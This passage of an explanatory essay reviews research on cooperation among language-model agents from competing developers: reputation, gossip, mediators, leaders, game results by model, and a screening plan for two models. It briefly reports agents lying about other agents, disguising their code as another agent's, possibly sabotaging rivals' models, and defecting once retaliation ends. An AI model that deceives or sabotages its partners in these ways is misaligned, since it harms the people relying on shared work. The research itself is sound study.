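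The gains from contracts weren't shared evenly. Gemini without reasoning scored 114%, which is possible because contracts move points between players, while Claude scored 56%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts. Contracts may also be too complicated for weaker models, since in a stag hunt, contracts were the only rule that failed to get GPT-4o and Qwen3 to cooperate.

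A mediator publishes a plan in advance and then moves for any agent that chooses to delegate to it. A good plan for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for an agent that delegates alone, so that delegating never leaves an agent open to exploitation. If its partner delegates, an agent gets 3 + 3*a* by delegating too, while the best it can do by staying out is usually 1 + *a*. Delegating is better for any weight *a* above −1, so even slightly hostile agents do better by delegating, without fines or trust in each other.

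Mediation requires agents that trust the mediator and recognise a good offer, and the mediator must really control both agents' moves. GPT-4o scored only 24% with a mediator. In some of its reasoning, it identified delegating as the best option but chose at random anyway to "stay unpredictable".

### Reputation and gossip

Reputation extends the incentives of repeated play to agents that may never meet again. An agent that cheats one partner loses the help of others if they hear about it. This should help against hostility aimed at one developer, because an agent that sabotages only a competitor's models would still damage its reputation with everyone else.

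Reputation did worst of the four rules in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Adding the records of a partner's past partners should in theory help agents distinguish a justified punishment from an unprovoked defection, but it lowered the score from 32% to 23%.

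Agents did much better when they could pass judgment in words. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which one agent can give up something so that another gains more. No two agents meet twice, and only the pair involved sees what happened. In one version, the recipient then posted a message about the donor to the whole community, in one of five tones.

Without these messages, all four models that the researchers class as reasoning models always refused to help. With them, DeepSeek-V3.1 helped 100% of the time, o4-mini 98%, Kimi K2 73% and Qwen3 69%. Among the four they class as chat models, Llama 4 Maverick's rate of helping rose from 0% to 94% and GPT-4o mini's from 36% to 99%. Each figure is an average of only five runs, and the results for Kimi K2 and Qwen3 varied widely between runs.

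In theory, agents can keep helping one another if the weight they place on the future is at least the cost of helping divided by the benefit. If helping costs 1 point and gives the recipient 3, the threshold is one third. It rises to one half for agents that place a weight of −0.2 on one another's points. The reasoning models roughly followed this logic. They helped more when the future counted for more, and, with or without gossip, they mostly stopped helping when they knew when the game would end.

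The danger is that agents will lie. Zhu and colleagues added two attackers that always refused to help, praised each other and falsely accused the other agents. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the attackers, because they checked the messages against their own experience. Replacing the messages with a 0 or 1 made cooperation fall sharply unless the agents had been told which number meant "good".

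It's hard to say why gossip worked so much better in Zhu and colleagues' experiment than records did in Tewolde and colleagues'. Agents may learn from written judgments how to respond to an act, whereas they have to work it out from a list of moves. But Zhu and colleagues also report each model separately, apparently in communities of its own kind, and they gave future payoffs much more weight. Gossip among strangers running on competing models remains a harder case. An earlier paper, *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025), also used reputation to sustain cooperation, but according to Zhu and colleagues, its experiment included altruistic agents from the start.

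Reputation can also fail when everyone is honest. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites 2018 work on eight well-known rules for judging others. These rules can become unstable once observers have seen different events. If one agent saw the offence and another saw only the retaliation, they'll disagree about who deserves help.

### Punishment by peers

Agents can also fine each other directly, as in the common-pot game described earlier, but the punisher usually loses something too. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to take 3 from an offender. This deters an agent with *a* = −0.2, for which any penalty above 2.6 is enough. But the punisher values the act at −1 − 3*a*, which is positive only if its own *a* is below −1/3. An indifferent agent will leave the punishing to others unless it expects something in return.

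Spiteful agents are therefore the most willing to punish for its own sake, but spite gives them the same reason to fine cooperators as defectors. In the common-pot game, the smaller models fined larger contributors more, so giving such agents the power to punish could discourage the cooperation it was meant to protect. An agent that is fined may also see the fine as an attack and retaliate.

Criticism avoids much of this, because the critic gives up almost nothing. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, reasoning models mostly criticised agents that refused to help, while chat models mostly posted neutral comments. Chen found that criticism can also repair relations. After members of an agent's own group turned on it, a public reprimand from the rest of the group restored the agent's relations with the group better than an apology or restitution from the offenders. This fits Chen's wider finding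 that agents copy what they see their group do, since the agent learns from a reprimand that the group doesn't approve.

### Leaders

A leader can set a common rule when a group's members can't agree on one. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents that harvested a shared resource, such as fish in a lake, for up to six cycles. The stock regrew after each harvest, but the game ended if the agents took too much. Each agent chose its harvest in private. The leader proposed a policy, saw what everyone had taken, and reported back to the group, but could not fine anyone.

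Across all their simulations, groups with elected leaders harvested 55% more in total than groups without leaders and lasted 129% longer. They also harvested 17% more than groups with appointed leaders. The table shows the results for eight agents running on GPT-4o with instructions to be truthful.

| Leader | Total harvest | Cycles survived (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 |
| Elected (average) | 179 | 4.5 |
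| Appointed, cares about the group and itself | 221 | 5.8 |
| Appointed, puts the group first | 182 | 5.2 |
| Appointed, cares about itself | 165 | 3.2 |
| Appointed, wants to beat the others | 101 | 1.1 |

Groups did better under the best appointed leader than under elected ones, but did worse under the worst appointed leader than with no leader. Elections mainly protected groups from the worst leader, since competitive candidates often received no votes. This protection is useful when nobody knows a candidate's disposition in advance.

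Part of the elected groups' gain over leaderless groups may have come from the candidates' restraint rather than from having a leader. Four of the eight agents in the elected groups were candidates with assigned personalities, and some of these took very little for themselves. Their restraint can't explain the whole gain, because the best results came from one well-chosen leader among seven ordinary agents.

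Elections worked badly when most candidates were selfish and the instructions allowed them to lie. GPT-4o groups in this condition survived 1.8 cycles, about the same as groups without a leader. In a team that mixes model families, agents that can see each other's model names may also vote for their own family's candidate regardless of policy.

### When the agents have different owners

In all these experiments, the researchers kept the records, enforced the contracts and counted the votes. Two companies whose agents meet in a shared codebase may have nobody to do this. Reid and colleagues divide deployments by how much governance the agents share. In the first situation, one organisation controls every agent. In the second, several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment. In the third, the agents meet on the open internet, with no central authority. Any one organisation has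 less control at each step. The two programmers are in the second situation if they agree on rules before they start, and close to the third if they don't.

The first thing agents lack without common control is a lasting identity. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the remaining gaps. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) shows why identity matters with a mathematical model in which an agent can cheat, abandon its name and start again. In the model, a good reputation gives the agent more to lose by cheating, but also more to gain, because clients trust it with more valuable work.

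For example, suppose an agent with a good record earns 100 a month and a newcomer earns 20. If building a new record takes six months, abandoning the old one costs the agent 480, so cheating pays only if the agent can take more than that. If it takes one month, the cost is 80, and a deposit of 400 that the agent forfeits for cheating would make up the difference. Hostility raises the penalty needed to deter cheating. An agent that gives its victim's losses a weight of −0.2 would value 1,000 of damage to the victim at 200, even if it stole nothing.

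Gatta and colleagues note that deposits also make honest work more expensive, which can affect how much effort an honest agent puts in. If other agents treat newcomers better than partners with a good record, as the models did in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, an agent loses even less by starting again as a newcomer.

A lasting name may not be enough either, because a principal can keep an agent's name and replace the model, instructions or memory behind it. The old record is then a poor guide to how the agent will behave. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) goes further, arguing that language model agents lack the grounding that reputation mechanisms need.

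The second missing piece is a record that nobody can forge. Digital signatures would make it harder for agents to disguise their code as another agent's, as they did in Anthropic's backend experiment. ERC-8004, an existing proposal, would keep registries of agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain, where past entries are hard to alter. But the registries could still contain false reviews, and Gatta and colleagues point out that one owner could create many identities to write them.

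Finally, someone has to settle disputes. Under ERC-8183, a related proposal, a client pays for a job in advance, and an evaluator decides whether to pay the worker or refund the client. This works for a job with a clear test, but less well for a dispute over whether agent A was entitled to change the date format, because that depends on what both principals wanted. An evaluator that is a language model may also favor work by models from its own family.

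*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) tests rules including sanctions and a judicial mechanism in a simulated marketplace. The researchers gave the simulated court its authority. Between real companies, the principals have to grant that authority, preferably before a dispute starts. Agents can improvise a truce on their own, but they can't give up what their principals asked for. The two programmers could name their customer as arbitrator, let either agent refer a conflict to her, and agree that both agents stop editing the disputed file until she answers. She would need access to the log of changes and the power to reverse them.

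### Records without group names

Reputation works only if agents can recognise each other, but visible model names can split a team into factions. Replacing model names with individual numbers could let agents recognise each other without encouraging factions, if each number were permanent and came with a record of that agent's own conduct. If a principal replaced the model behind an agent, the record could show the date of the change without naming either model.

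As described earlier, numbers alone produced no factions in the election games, and most of the models Chen tested gave more weight to an individual's record than to its group. Chen also found that when one member of a group behaved badly, agents gave less to that member but didn't punish the others.

However, hiding group names may come too late for a team that has already split. In Chen's experiment, after ten rounds in which each group had favored its own members, several of the stronger OpenAI models had learned who belonged to which group and still gave only to their own side when the choice showed just individual names. Honest newcomers would also be at a disadvantage until they had a record.

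An experimenter could test the idea by running the same mixed teams with and without individual records, and with and without model names. Each team would include one agent that consistently broke its promises. If individual records are enough, the teams that saw records but no model names should learn to avoid that agent without avoiding other agents running on the same model.

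## What predicts whether a team of different models will cooperate

Developers can only roughly predict whether models from competing companies will cooperate on a team. The task's payoffs and the agents' instructions predict cooperation better than which companies made the models. Testing each model alone also reveals little about how a pair will behave, because most models cooperate far more with some partners than with others.

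### How much models differ

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 standard games over 51,906 trials. Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, played one another, copies of themselves, and fixed strategies such as tit for tat. The other nine, all leading models, played only the fixed strategies. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the players were given the number of rounds and every earlier move.

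The models behaved much alike in games of competition and coordination, but very differently in games of cooperation, such as the prisoner's dilemma and contributing to a common pot. Affonso measured the spread in scores with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). It was 0.06 for coordination games, so a typical model's score was within about 6% of the average, and 0.11 for games that reward thinking several steps ahead.

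For cooperation, Affonso instead emphasises the 48-fold difference between Claude Opus 4.6, which cooperated 71.5% of the time, and GPT-5 Nano, which cooperated 1.5% of the time. This ratio depends heavily on the lowest score and would fall to 11 without GPT-5 Nano. It exaggerates the contrast with coordination, but the contrast is real. The coefficient of variation for the 25 published cooperation rates is about 0.52, almost nine times the figure for coordination.

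The agreement on coordination is less reassuring than it sounds, because Affonso counted two players as coordinated whenever their choices matched, including in the stag hunt. Two agents that both kept the old data format would therefore score as well as two that both switched.

### Developers and generations

The table shows how often some of these models cooperated, averaged over ten cooperation games.

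| Developer | Cheaper models, which also played one another | Leading models, which played only fixed strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5: 39.8% | Sonnet 4.5: 69.0%; Opus 4.5: 70.4%; Sonnet 4.6: 70.9%; Opus 4.6: 71.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3%; GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5%; GPT-5 Mini: 6.3%; GPT-5 Nano: 1.5% | GPT-4.1: 53.7%; GPT-5.3: 23.0%; GPT-5.4: 48.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3%; Gemini 2.5 Flash: 28.5%; Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8% | Gemini 3 Pro: 56.2%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 35.7% |

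A model's developer accounts for about 40% of the variance in cooperation rates among the 25 models. Sorting the models at random into seven groups of the same sizes would account for about 25% on average. These figures therefore give only modest support to Affonso's claim that the developer is the dominant predictor of cooperation.

Anthropic's lead may also owe something to its models' opponents. Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in the previous round about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Haiku 4.5's. If Haiku had met as many cooperative moves as Opus and responded at its usual rates, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time after the first round instead of 37%. That would close almost half the gap between them. (The correction is rough, because partners such as tit for tat cooperate more when the model does.)

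Newer models weren't consistently more or less cooperative. OpenAI's Mini models became much less cooperative over three generations, while Google's Flash models became much more cooperative. The trends were reversed among the companies' leading models, where GPT-5.4 cooperated more than GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro. The figures for leading models are imprecise, since each comes from only 56 to 90 games. A developer therefore can't use either company's trend to predict how cooperative its next model will be.

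Other experiments rank the companies differently. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Software then played the strategies against one another in 1,000-round matches. In a simulated population of 12 agents, the attitudes that scored better tended to spread until one took over.

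GPT-5.4 Mini produced the most cooperative populations, with cooperation taking over in up to 70% of runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the most aggressive: aggression took over in 77% of runs when two-thirds of the population started out aggressive and 10% of moves went wrong by accident. When all three attitudes started out equally common, no moves went wrong and the prompt was plain, aggression took over in only 2% of runs for each of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini.

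Changing the prompt had a large effect. When the researcher disguised the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, aggression took over in 24% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's runs. Claude's figure rose to 23% when it criticised and rewrote its own strategies. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the developer correlates most strongly with the outcome, but the prompt seems to matter at least as much.

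The researcher asked the models in this experiment to write aggressive strategies, so the results don't measure the models' own inclinations. A high figure may only mean that a model is good at writing such strategies. Each population used strategies from a single model, so the experiment didn't test mixed populations. Zúñiga Bolívar also cites earlier work by Vallinder and Hughes, in which Claude was the most cooperative and GPT the least. The games and model versions differed, so the two rankings don't necessarily contradict each other, but they give little reason to predict cooperation from a company's name.

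### From one model's record to a pair

A model's average cooperation rate does not show how it responds to its partner. Affonso's data include how often each model cooperated after its partner had cooperated or defected, and what it did at the end of a ten-round game.

| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
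| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

These figures allow a rough forecast for a pair if we assume that each model reacts only to its partner's last move, at the rates in the table. Over the first nine rounds, Opus 4.6 would cooperate about 78% of the time with a copy of itself, 59% with Gemini 3 Pro and 16% with GPT-5 Nano. Its cooperation with Gemini would start at 100% and fall to about 36% by round 9, because each model would sometimes defect and the other would rarely cooperate after a defection.

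Nobody has checked this forecast, because Affonso's experiment never paired the leading models with each other. The rates also combine ten games with different payoffs. But the cheaper models, which were paired with each other, showed a similar pattern. Cooperative models cooperated less when paired with models that defected, and most models cooperated at least as much with copies of themselves as with other models. The prompt called the partner only "another player", so a mixed pair can do worse than two copies even if neither agent knows the other's identity.

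When agents' work together has a known end, their behavior in the last round matters. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half its games in round 9 but in none in round 10, when its partner could no longer retaliate. A developer who measured only its average cooperation rate would miss this drop.

Affonso suggests that Claude models value cooperation in itself, because several still cooperated more than half the time in the last round. In the prisoner's dilemma over computing time, an agent will cooperate with a cooperator in the last round only if its goodwill weight is above 2/3. But an agent with a fixed weight that high would also cooperate with a defector, and Opus 4.6 rarely did. Levine's version of the formula, in which goodwill depends on the partner's attitude, fits this behavior better. Affonso also allows that these models may not apply the reasoning that leads from a known last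 round to defection.

Some models barely respond to whether they will meet a partner again, so the prospect of future rounds would be a weak incentive for them to cooperate. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when their partners kept changing. Qwen cooperated in every round in both cases, while Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%. Phi cooperated more with changing partners (50%) than with a fixed one (28%).

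### Instructions, language and payoffs

A single instruction can affect cooperation more than which developer made the model. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had three copies of the same model play a public goods game for ten rounds. Each player could put 10 points in a common pot, which the researchers multiplied and divided equally among the players. When told to be selfish, GPT-4o never contributed, Mistral Large contributed about 1% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed about 2% of the time.

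The researchers also varied the payoffs, multiplying the pot by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9, and all three models generally contributed more when the multiplier was higher. The goodwill weight predicts this, because in a single round, a player that values both partners equally should contribute if its weight is above 0.86 with the lowest multiplier, 0.25 with the middle one, and 0.017 with the highest. A developer who can reduce what an agent loses by cooperating therefore needs much less goodwill from the agents.

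The models also reacted to changes that shouldn't matter. In a prisoner's dilemma, multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the incentives unchanged. Yet GPT-4o defected more when the payoffs shrank, while Mistral Large defected more when they grew.

The language of the prompt changed contributions by up to 29 percentage points among players told to be cooperative. GPT-4o contributed much more in English than in Vietnamese, while Mistral Large contributed about equally in both. But Huynh and colleagues used only 6 to 10 runs per condition in this game. Their paper also contradicts itself about language in the prisoner's dilemma. The main text associates Vietnamese with constant defection, while an appendix reports that Vietnamese produced the most unconditional cooperation. The safest conclusion is that developers should test agents in the language the agents will use.

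These were older models, and newer ones may be steadier. Affonso planned to test how other cover stories, goals and personalities would affect the 25 models but didn't do so at scale.

### Using games to forecast teamwork

Games would be useful for screening models if they predicted how well agents work together on a longer job. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested whether they do, using 41 open-weight models from 12 families. Each model played six games with copies of itself, usually in two groups of five.

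One of these games, O-Ring, takes its name from the faulty part that destroyed the Space Shuttle Challenger. Ten workers in two teams share a pool of 200 units. Each worker withdraws between 0 and 10 units to improve its own work, and its quality is the number of units divided by 10. Each team then produces

1,000 × (units left in the pool / 200) × (the five members' qualities multiplied together).

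If both teams produce at least 50, every worker receives 20 points. Otherwise, no worker receives any. Either way, each worker loses one point for every unit it withdrew.

If everyone withdraws 6 units, each team produces about 54 and every worker gets 14 points. If one worker withdraws only 5, its team produces about 46 and the whole project fails. That worker then loses 5 points and the others lose 6. If nobody withdraws anything, everyone gets 0, and no worker can do better by withdrawing alone. O-Ring is much like a stag hunt, because withdrawing 6 units is worthwhile only if the other workers do the same.

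The researchers then gave the same models scientific work in 17,388 simulations. Four teams of two or three agents prepared a dataset, built a model of it, evaluated that model and wrote a report. All the agents in a simulation used the same language model and shared one budget. The datasets were synthetic, so the right answers were known, and GPT-5.4 Mini graded the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness.

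The table shows how each score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed when a model's result in a game was one standard deviation higher. The estimates adjust for factors including the model's size and its performance on three standard ability tests.

| Result in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-Ring: units withdrawn | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Weakest link: effort, where the lowest effort limits everyone's payoff | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
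| Collective risk: contribution toward a target the whole group must reach | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Common pool: units taken | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (could be zero) |
| Common pool with fines: units taken | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Public goods: contribution to one's own group | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

O-Ring is the only game in which models' behavior was related to all three scores in the same direction. Models that withdrew more units wrote slightly less accurate and much less complete reports. In the other games, the direction differed between scores. For example, models that contributed more to their own group wrote reports that were higher in quality but less accurate and less complete.

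The O-Ring result would be a quick warning sign if it held up. All six games together took about 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one scientific run. The researchers estimate that measuring a model's behaviour takes about 20 rounds of testing, or about as long as three scientific runs.

### Whether the forecast holds up

Kumar and colleagues call the prediction robust, but they describe it as an association and don't claim that cooperation caused better reports. A model's game results are the same in every scientific run, so the comparison is between 41 models, however many runs each one completed. The analysis used 11 characteristics of these models to explain the scores, and its published equation has no term for other differences between models, so the estimates are probably less certain than they appear.

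Such estimates can be unstable. The two common-pool games are nearly identical, but their estimated effects on quality are large and opposite (+0.651 and −0.520). When two measures overlap this much, an analysis can give each a large effect that mostly cancels out the other. These effects shrank to +0.418 and −0.261 in a check that measured the models' game behaviour separately from their reports, while the effects for O-Ring changed much less.

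The O-Ring result is also hard to interpret. The researchers conclude that models that invest in team production write better reports, but workers in this game invest by withdrawing units, and the result links heavier withdrawal to worse reports. A worker that withdraws fewer than 6 units can ruin the project. Withdrawing more than 6 is usually wasteful, but it may be a sensible precaution, since a worker that expects a teammate to withdraw only 5 can save the project by withdrawing 7. The result therefore doesn't show that more cooperative models write better reports.

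Larger budgets made no detectable difference to any of the scores, which suggests that models that withdrew heavily in the game did not also use up the shared budget and leave their reports unfinished. At the prices the researchers set, a typical run cost about 15 cents, while the smallest budget was 50 cents. Most teams probably never had to compete for money, so the scientific work was a weak test of sharing scarce resources.

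Some small models also looked cooperative only because they tended to choose high numbers. They put nearly the maximum effort into the weakest-link game, which was ideal, but they also took nearly the maximum from the common pool, which was the most selfish choice. They contributed about 9 units a round toward the collective target, when a fair share was 1.25. A developer who tested them only on the weakest-link game would wrongly conclude that they were cooperative.

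The forecast may not apply to mixed teams, even if it is sound for teams of copies. In both the games and the scientific work, every agent's partners ran on the same model it did. Two models that each work well with copies of themselves might use different conventions or react badly to each other's occasional defections, as in the forecast for Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro.

### Reasoning, team size and rival teams

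In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the type of game mattered far more than any characteristic of the models. Models came close to the best collective outcome 64% of the time in the weakest-link game, but only 2.4% of the time in the public goods game and 0.5% in the common-pool game. An agent in the weakest-link game gains by matching its partners' high effort, whereas in the other two it always gains by taking or keeping more. A developer can learn a lot about how likely a team is to cooperate by working out which kind of game the team's task resembles.

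Reasoning has no consistent effect on cooperation. Kumar and colleagues cite *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025), which found that reasoning models tended to free-ride in public goods games. Their own comparison, which included models run with and without reasoning on the same weights, found no clear difference across six games, but it was too imprecise to rule out a modest effect in either direction. In Affonso's games, reasoning made little difference to Claude Haiku 4.5 (39.3% with it and 39.8% without) or Gemini 2.5 Flash (26.5% and 28.5%).

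These findings may be compatible. Careful reasoning can lead an agent in a public goods game to notice that it always ends a single round with more points if it contributes none, and an agent in a stag hunt to notice that both sides gain by cooperating. An average over several kinds of game could hide both effects.

In Kumar and colleagues' games, asking agents to consider what others think and want moved their choices 3.5% of the way from the selfish outcome to the best collective one. In the scientific work, it made reports a little more complete but had no clear effect on their accuracy or quality, and it didn't change how often teams used each other's work.

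Team size made no clear difference in the games, which had 3 to 10 agents per group. In the scientific work, adding a third agent to each team raised accuracy by 0.008 and quality by 0.014 but lowered completeness by 0.046. Larger teams of copies of one model may make the same choices as each other, as the agents in Anthropic's game-building test did.

Competition with another team might also bring teammates together, but these games can't show whether it does, because they always had two groups and there was no single group for comparison. In the public goods game, an agent could give to its own group or to everyone. Giving to its own group also produced the larger total return, so an agent may have done so for efficiency rather than out of loyalty. The published instructions also misstated the size of some groups, which could have affected what agents expected to gain.

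### Mixed teams

Mixed teams can cooperate well when their members' goals are aligned. In the election and exclusion games described earlier, when agents couldn't see each other's model families, teams that mixed three to five families usually succeeded at every task except one that was nearly impossible. This suggests that mixing models doesn't by itself prevent cooperation, at least in simple games.

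There is much less evidence about mixed teams outside games. Long-running projects such as the AI Village can reveal problems developers hadn't thought to test for. But these projects have no comparison groups, so they can't show whether mixing the models caused the problems or how often the same problems would occur in another team.

### Screening two models for one job

If the two programmers have a few days before they start, they can test whether an agent on model X can work with an agent on model Y. They should test with the exact versions, instructions and language they plan to use, since changing any of these could alter the result.

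The programmers could start with a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, because these games are easy to run. They should record how each model responds to cooperation and to defection, and what it does in the last round. They should also include a game in which the higher number is the selfish choice, to catch a model that always picks high numbers. If model Y defected regardless of what its partner did, the programmers would have good reason to investigate further or to add penalties for defecting. If both models cooperated when their partner did, that would justify moving on to the next test, but it wouldn't show that they can write software together.

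Next, they could run practice tasks that resemble the real job, 200 times under each condition. The results below are invented.

| Who does the task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One agent on X does both halves | 64% |
| One agent on Y does both halves | 60% |
| Two agents on X | 42% |
| Two agents on Y | 36% |
| One on X and one on Y, names hidden | 38% |
| One on X and one on Y, names visible | 24% |

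Single-agent success rates should come first, because a pair is unlikely to succeed at a task that neither model can do alone. Here, single agents succeed 62% of the time on average, while pairs of copies succeed 39%. Dividing the work therefore lowers the success rate by 23 percentage points, even with no rival involved. If the programmers could give the whole job to one agent, that would help more than anything else in the table.

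The mixed pair with hidden names succeeds 38% of the time, about as often as pairs of copies. This is encouraging, but with 200 runs the margin of error is about 8 points, so mixing the models could still lower the success rate by as much as 9 points. If the mixed pair had done much worse, the programmers should have looked for incompatible habits, such as different assumptions about file formats, before suspecting hostility, because neither agent would have known which model its partner was.

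Showing the names lowers the success rate by another 14 points, which is too much to attribute to chance. The programmers would be justified in hiding the names, but not in concluding that either model is hostile. They could check whether the label is responsible by falsely telling each agent that its partner runs on the same model. If the success rate returned to about 38%, the agents would be reacting to the names and not to each other's work. Detecting a drop of only 4 points, like the one in the smallest election teams, would take more than 1,000 runs per condition.

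Only then would it be worth testing for hostility directly. The programmers could give the agent on X the stag-hunt test described earlier, varying both the stated chance that its partner will switch and the partner's name. The results would call for different responses:

- **It starts to switch at about 75% for every partner.** The agent puts no negative weight on Y's success. The lower success rate probably comes from distrust, and evidence that Y's work is sound might help.
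- **It starts at 75% for an unnamed partner but 94% for Y.** The agent acts as if its goodwill weight toward Y were about −0.2. It might still cooperate if the gains were larger or the risk smaller.
- **It never switches with Y, even at 100%, but does with other partners.** This would be evidence of hostility, provided the agent understands the payoffs and believes the stated probability. The programmers should choose another model or hide the name.

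Even the last result would apply only to this version of X, with these instructions. It wouldn't show that all of the company's models are hostile to Y, or that X would sabotage Y's code.

The programmers should finish with a trial on a copy of the real codebase, where neither agent can do lasting damage, and read the logs as well as the final score. They would also need to repeat the tests whenever either company updates its model. In Affonso's games, for example, GPT-5 Mini cooperated far less often than GPT-4.1 Mini.
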